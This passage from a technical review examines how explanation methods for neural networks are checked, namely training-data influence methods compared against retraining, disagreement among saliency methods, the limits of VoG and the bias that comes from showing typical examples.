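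The dog example suggests that the objection is right. The network could have used the head as ordinary evidence for "dog" and still needed the picture in training because the body suggested "horse". An explanation that highlights only the head may correctly identify the evidence for the label, but it doesn't show why the network had to memorize the picture.

The method may not suit every task. Zheng and Jiang left out their results for deciding whether one sentence follows from another because they found them hard to interpret. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) later applied a related idea to predictions for new images, looking for the features in training images that most affected a prediction. It showed that its method finds the right feature in a simplified mathematical setting.

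### Checking influence methods by retraining

Influence methods explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it. Unlike saliency maps, these methods can be checked against the results of retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the ground truth for an example's influence as the average change in a prediction when models are trained without that example. The memorization score measures this change for the example's own label.

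In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared two influence methods with exact retraining. They trained GPT-2 Small on 1,024 passages, then trained it again 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. For each of 487 other texts, they ranked the 50 removals by how much each changed the model's loss on that text, and compared this ranking with the one each method predicted.

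The average Spearman correlation was 0.365 for LoGRA, an existing method, and 0.397 for LoRIF, the paper's own method. If the values followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.4 would mean a method puts about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The retraining averages contain some noise, which may lower the correlation. Even so, neither method can reliably tell which of two training passages is more influential.

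The rankings are more useful for large groups. When Li and colleagues removed the quarter of a larger training set that LoRIF ranked highest for a given text, the model's perplexity on that text rose by 13.1 on average (lower perplexity means better prediction). Removing the lowest-ranked quarter reduced perplexity by 4.2. Both removals shortened training equally, so shorter training can't explain the difference. But the test used only 10 texts.

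An example can also look relevant without having much effect. Li and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the top training example was to each query. They also trained the model for one more step on the retrieved examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the query's answer. This increase is a proxy for influence, because the test adds training instead of removing an example. RepSim, the third method they compared, retrieves examples whose internal representations are similar to the query's.

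| Method | Relevance rating | Effect of one more training step |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

RepSim's examples looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect, so people who judged these explanations by appearance would prefer the worse one. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) reached a similar result by retraining language models on 100 random subsets of their data. Scores from earlier methods based on representations correlated poorly with the retrained models' outputs. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) tested image models on a case with a known answer, a training picture that had leaked into the test data. TracIn, which estimates influence from gradients during training, often found pictures that looked similar but missed the leaked one.

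Some tests of influence methods don't require retraining. TracIn's original paper, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), planted wrong labels and checked whether those examples had the highest self-influence. Passing this test is weak evidence that a method can explain predictions for other examples, because simple measures such as learning speed also find planted labels. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), randomness in training can also give two identical examples TracIn scores that differ by several orders of magnitude. A version that uses saved checkpoints gives them the same score.

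Near-duplicates cause the same problem for influence methods as for the memorization score. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for influence methods, explains that its methods treat the effect of removing a group as roughly the sum of the effects of removing each member. If a network can learn a label from either of two near-identical pictures, removing either one alone has no effect, so the sum is zero, even though removing both makes the network fail. The library can compare its scores with hundreds of retraining runs.

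Researchers can also construct the data so that the right answer is known. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests whether methods can trace a fact to the training documents that contain it, while varying the number of redundant and distracting documents. Both kinds made attribution less accurate.

The evidence so far that self-influence agrees with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores is indirect. Zheng and Jiang found that removing the CIFAR-10 pictures with the highest self-influence reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, as Feldman and Zhang had found with their scores on ImageNet. But two methods can both produce this result and still rank individual pictures differently. Comparing self-influence directly with Feldman and Zhang's published scores would take little extra compute.

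Some researchers already use influence estimates in place of retraining. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence in Waterbirds with a method called TRAK and found higher values for minority groups such as waterbirds on land. We would expect this if networks memorize those pictures, but it doesn't show that the estimate for each picture is accurate.

In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) used a different substitute. They assigned each example a fixed part of the network that never trained on it, and compared that part's loss with the loss of the rest. Examples with random labels scored higher, as expected, but Liu and colleagues did not check the scores against retraining.

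### Why saliency methods disagree about easy texts

Saliency methods have no equivalent of retraining, so researchers often check whether different methods agree. Jukić and colleagues did this for four methods on four text datasets. They grouped the texts using ideas from dataset cartography, which follows a model's predictions during training. They called a text easy if the model got it right in all five epochs, ambiguous if it got it right in two or three, and hard if it never did.

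The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the methods' word scores. The paper doesn't name the model for these figures, but they closely match its overall averages for DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer.

| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy, after regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (subjective or objective text) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
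| TREC (types of question) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Agreement between the saliency methods was highest for ambiguous texts on every dataset, and lowest for easy texts on all but TREC. Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the label that small changes hardly affect the prediction, leaving the methods little to measure.

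For example, suppose a simple model adds up the evidence from each word and converts the total into a probability with the standard logistic formula. If three positive words each contribute 2, the probability of "positive" is 99.8%, and removing one word only reduces it to 98.2%. If one word contributes 2 and another contributes −1.5, the probability is 62%, and removing the positive word reduces it to 18%, which makes that word's importance much easier to detect.

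The paper's measurements fit this explanation. For easy texts, the model's internal representation tended to change less when the input changed slightly. But this is a correlation, and Jukić and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. The last column of the table shows the results after they trained the model to keep each word's internal representation close to its original one. Agreement rose in all three groups, with little loss of accuracy in most cases.

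They argue that a single model can have only one correct ranking of words, so disagreement means that at least one method is wrong. This holds only if all the methods measure the same kind of importance. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either. Two of the methods, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, had a correlation of 1.00 on the study's other model, probably because their calculations are so similar.

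The measure of agreement also matters. In one of the paper's examples, two methods both give "great" by far the highest score in a sentence, but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's $\tau$ between their scores is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

The study shows that an easy example is not necessarily easy to explain. It doesn't show whether explanation methods agree more about memorized examples, because it grouped texts by predictions during training rather than by the predictions of models trained without those texts.

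### Why VoG is a poor check on gradient saliency

VoG may not be an independent check on plain gradient saliency maps. It measures how the gradients, which give the network's sensitivity to each pixel, change during training, and the map shows those same gradients at the end of training. If the final checkpoint is one of those used for VoG, the score is calculated partly from the map.

Saliency maps and VoG both use gradients, so they can agree because they share a flaw. Suppose a network recognises a chair from either its seat or its armrests, so that a small change to one has no effect while the other is visible. The gradients for both parts are close to zero, even though the network depends on them. The saliency map is therefore almost blank over both parts, and VoG from late checkpoints is low. Someone who took the low VoG as confirmation of the map would wrongly conclude that neither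 part mattered.

Some of the agreement is also automatic. If an image's class score becomes ten times as sensitive to every pixel at every checkpoint, the saliency map's values and the unnormalised VoG score both increase tenfold. A correlation between strong saliency maps and high VoG would therefore be weak evidence that either is right. Input curvature, loss sensitivity and cumulative sample gradient have a similar problem, because they depend on how the loss responds to the pixels.

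The C-score and the memorization score are more independent of saliency maps than VoG is, because researchers calculate them from predicted labels without using pixel gradients. Researchers could use either score to group images, then test saliency maps on each group. This is only a proposal, and none of these studies shows that either score can identify an unfaithful map. VoG can still help people choose a varied set of images for testing an explanation method, as long as the test itself uses other evidence.

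### Which examples to display

Papers often illustrate an explanation method with a few images, and typical images can make the method look better than it is. Typical images tend to show one centred object on a plain background, so a method that always highlights the middle of the picture will look sensible. A cluttered picture, or one with the object near the edge, is more likely to reveal the problem.

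Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, found that difficulty had a large effect on written explanations. They ranked examples from Winogrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank and two possible answers, by a trained model's average confidence in the correct answer. People wrote general rules to explain the answers to the 500 easiest examples, the 500 hardest and 100 of medium difficulty. GPT-3 wrote rules for 100 easy and 100 hard examples, with five human explanations of similar sentences as a guide.

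Three people compared each GPT-3 explanation with a human one. On easy examples, GPT-3's rules supported the answer about as well as the human rules, but the human rules were more general, with a win rate 20 percentage points higher. On hard examples, the human rules' win rate was 40 points higher for supporting the answer and 38 points higher for generality. For a hard sentence about choosing a T-shirt or a sweater in hot weather, GPT-3's rule was "If X is hot, then Y should be worn." GPT-3's grammar was about as good as people's at every level of difficulty, so good grammar didn't indicate a good explanation.

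A demonstration that used only easy examples would have suggested that GPT-3 explained answers almost as well as people. But the study measured how acceptable the explanations were, not whether they were faithful. The study gave GPT-3 the correct answer to explain, so its explanations didn't have to describe how it would have chosen an answer itself.

The choice of images also affects what people believe about a model. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw saliency maps mentioned highlighted features such as legs and tails more often, and general properties such as background and colour less often. The paper recommends adding a measure of how much each feature matters to a class as a whole, because a map covers only one image. If all the images shown are typical, people may not notice that the model relies on the background for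 unusual ones.

Reporting results for a random sample reduces the risk that a few good examples will hide a method's failures. Li and colleagues showed selected examples of their method's output, but also rated its top result for 1,000 queries on each of two models. The top result was completely irrelevant for 17.8% of the queries on one model and 16.0% on the other.

Difficulty scores could make such samples more informative. Researchers could average a ranking over several runs, choose images at random from its typical, middle and atypical parts before seeing any explanations, and report the size of each part. They should also check the labels of the most atypical images, because an explanation of a mislabelled picture may look wrong even when it is faithful. None of these studies tested whether showing examples this way helps people recognise unfaithful explanations.
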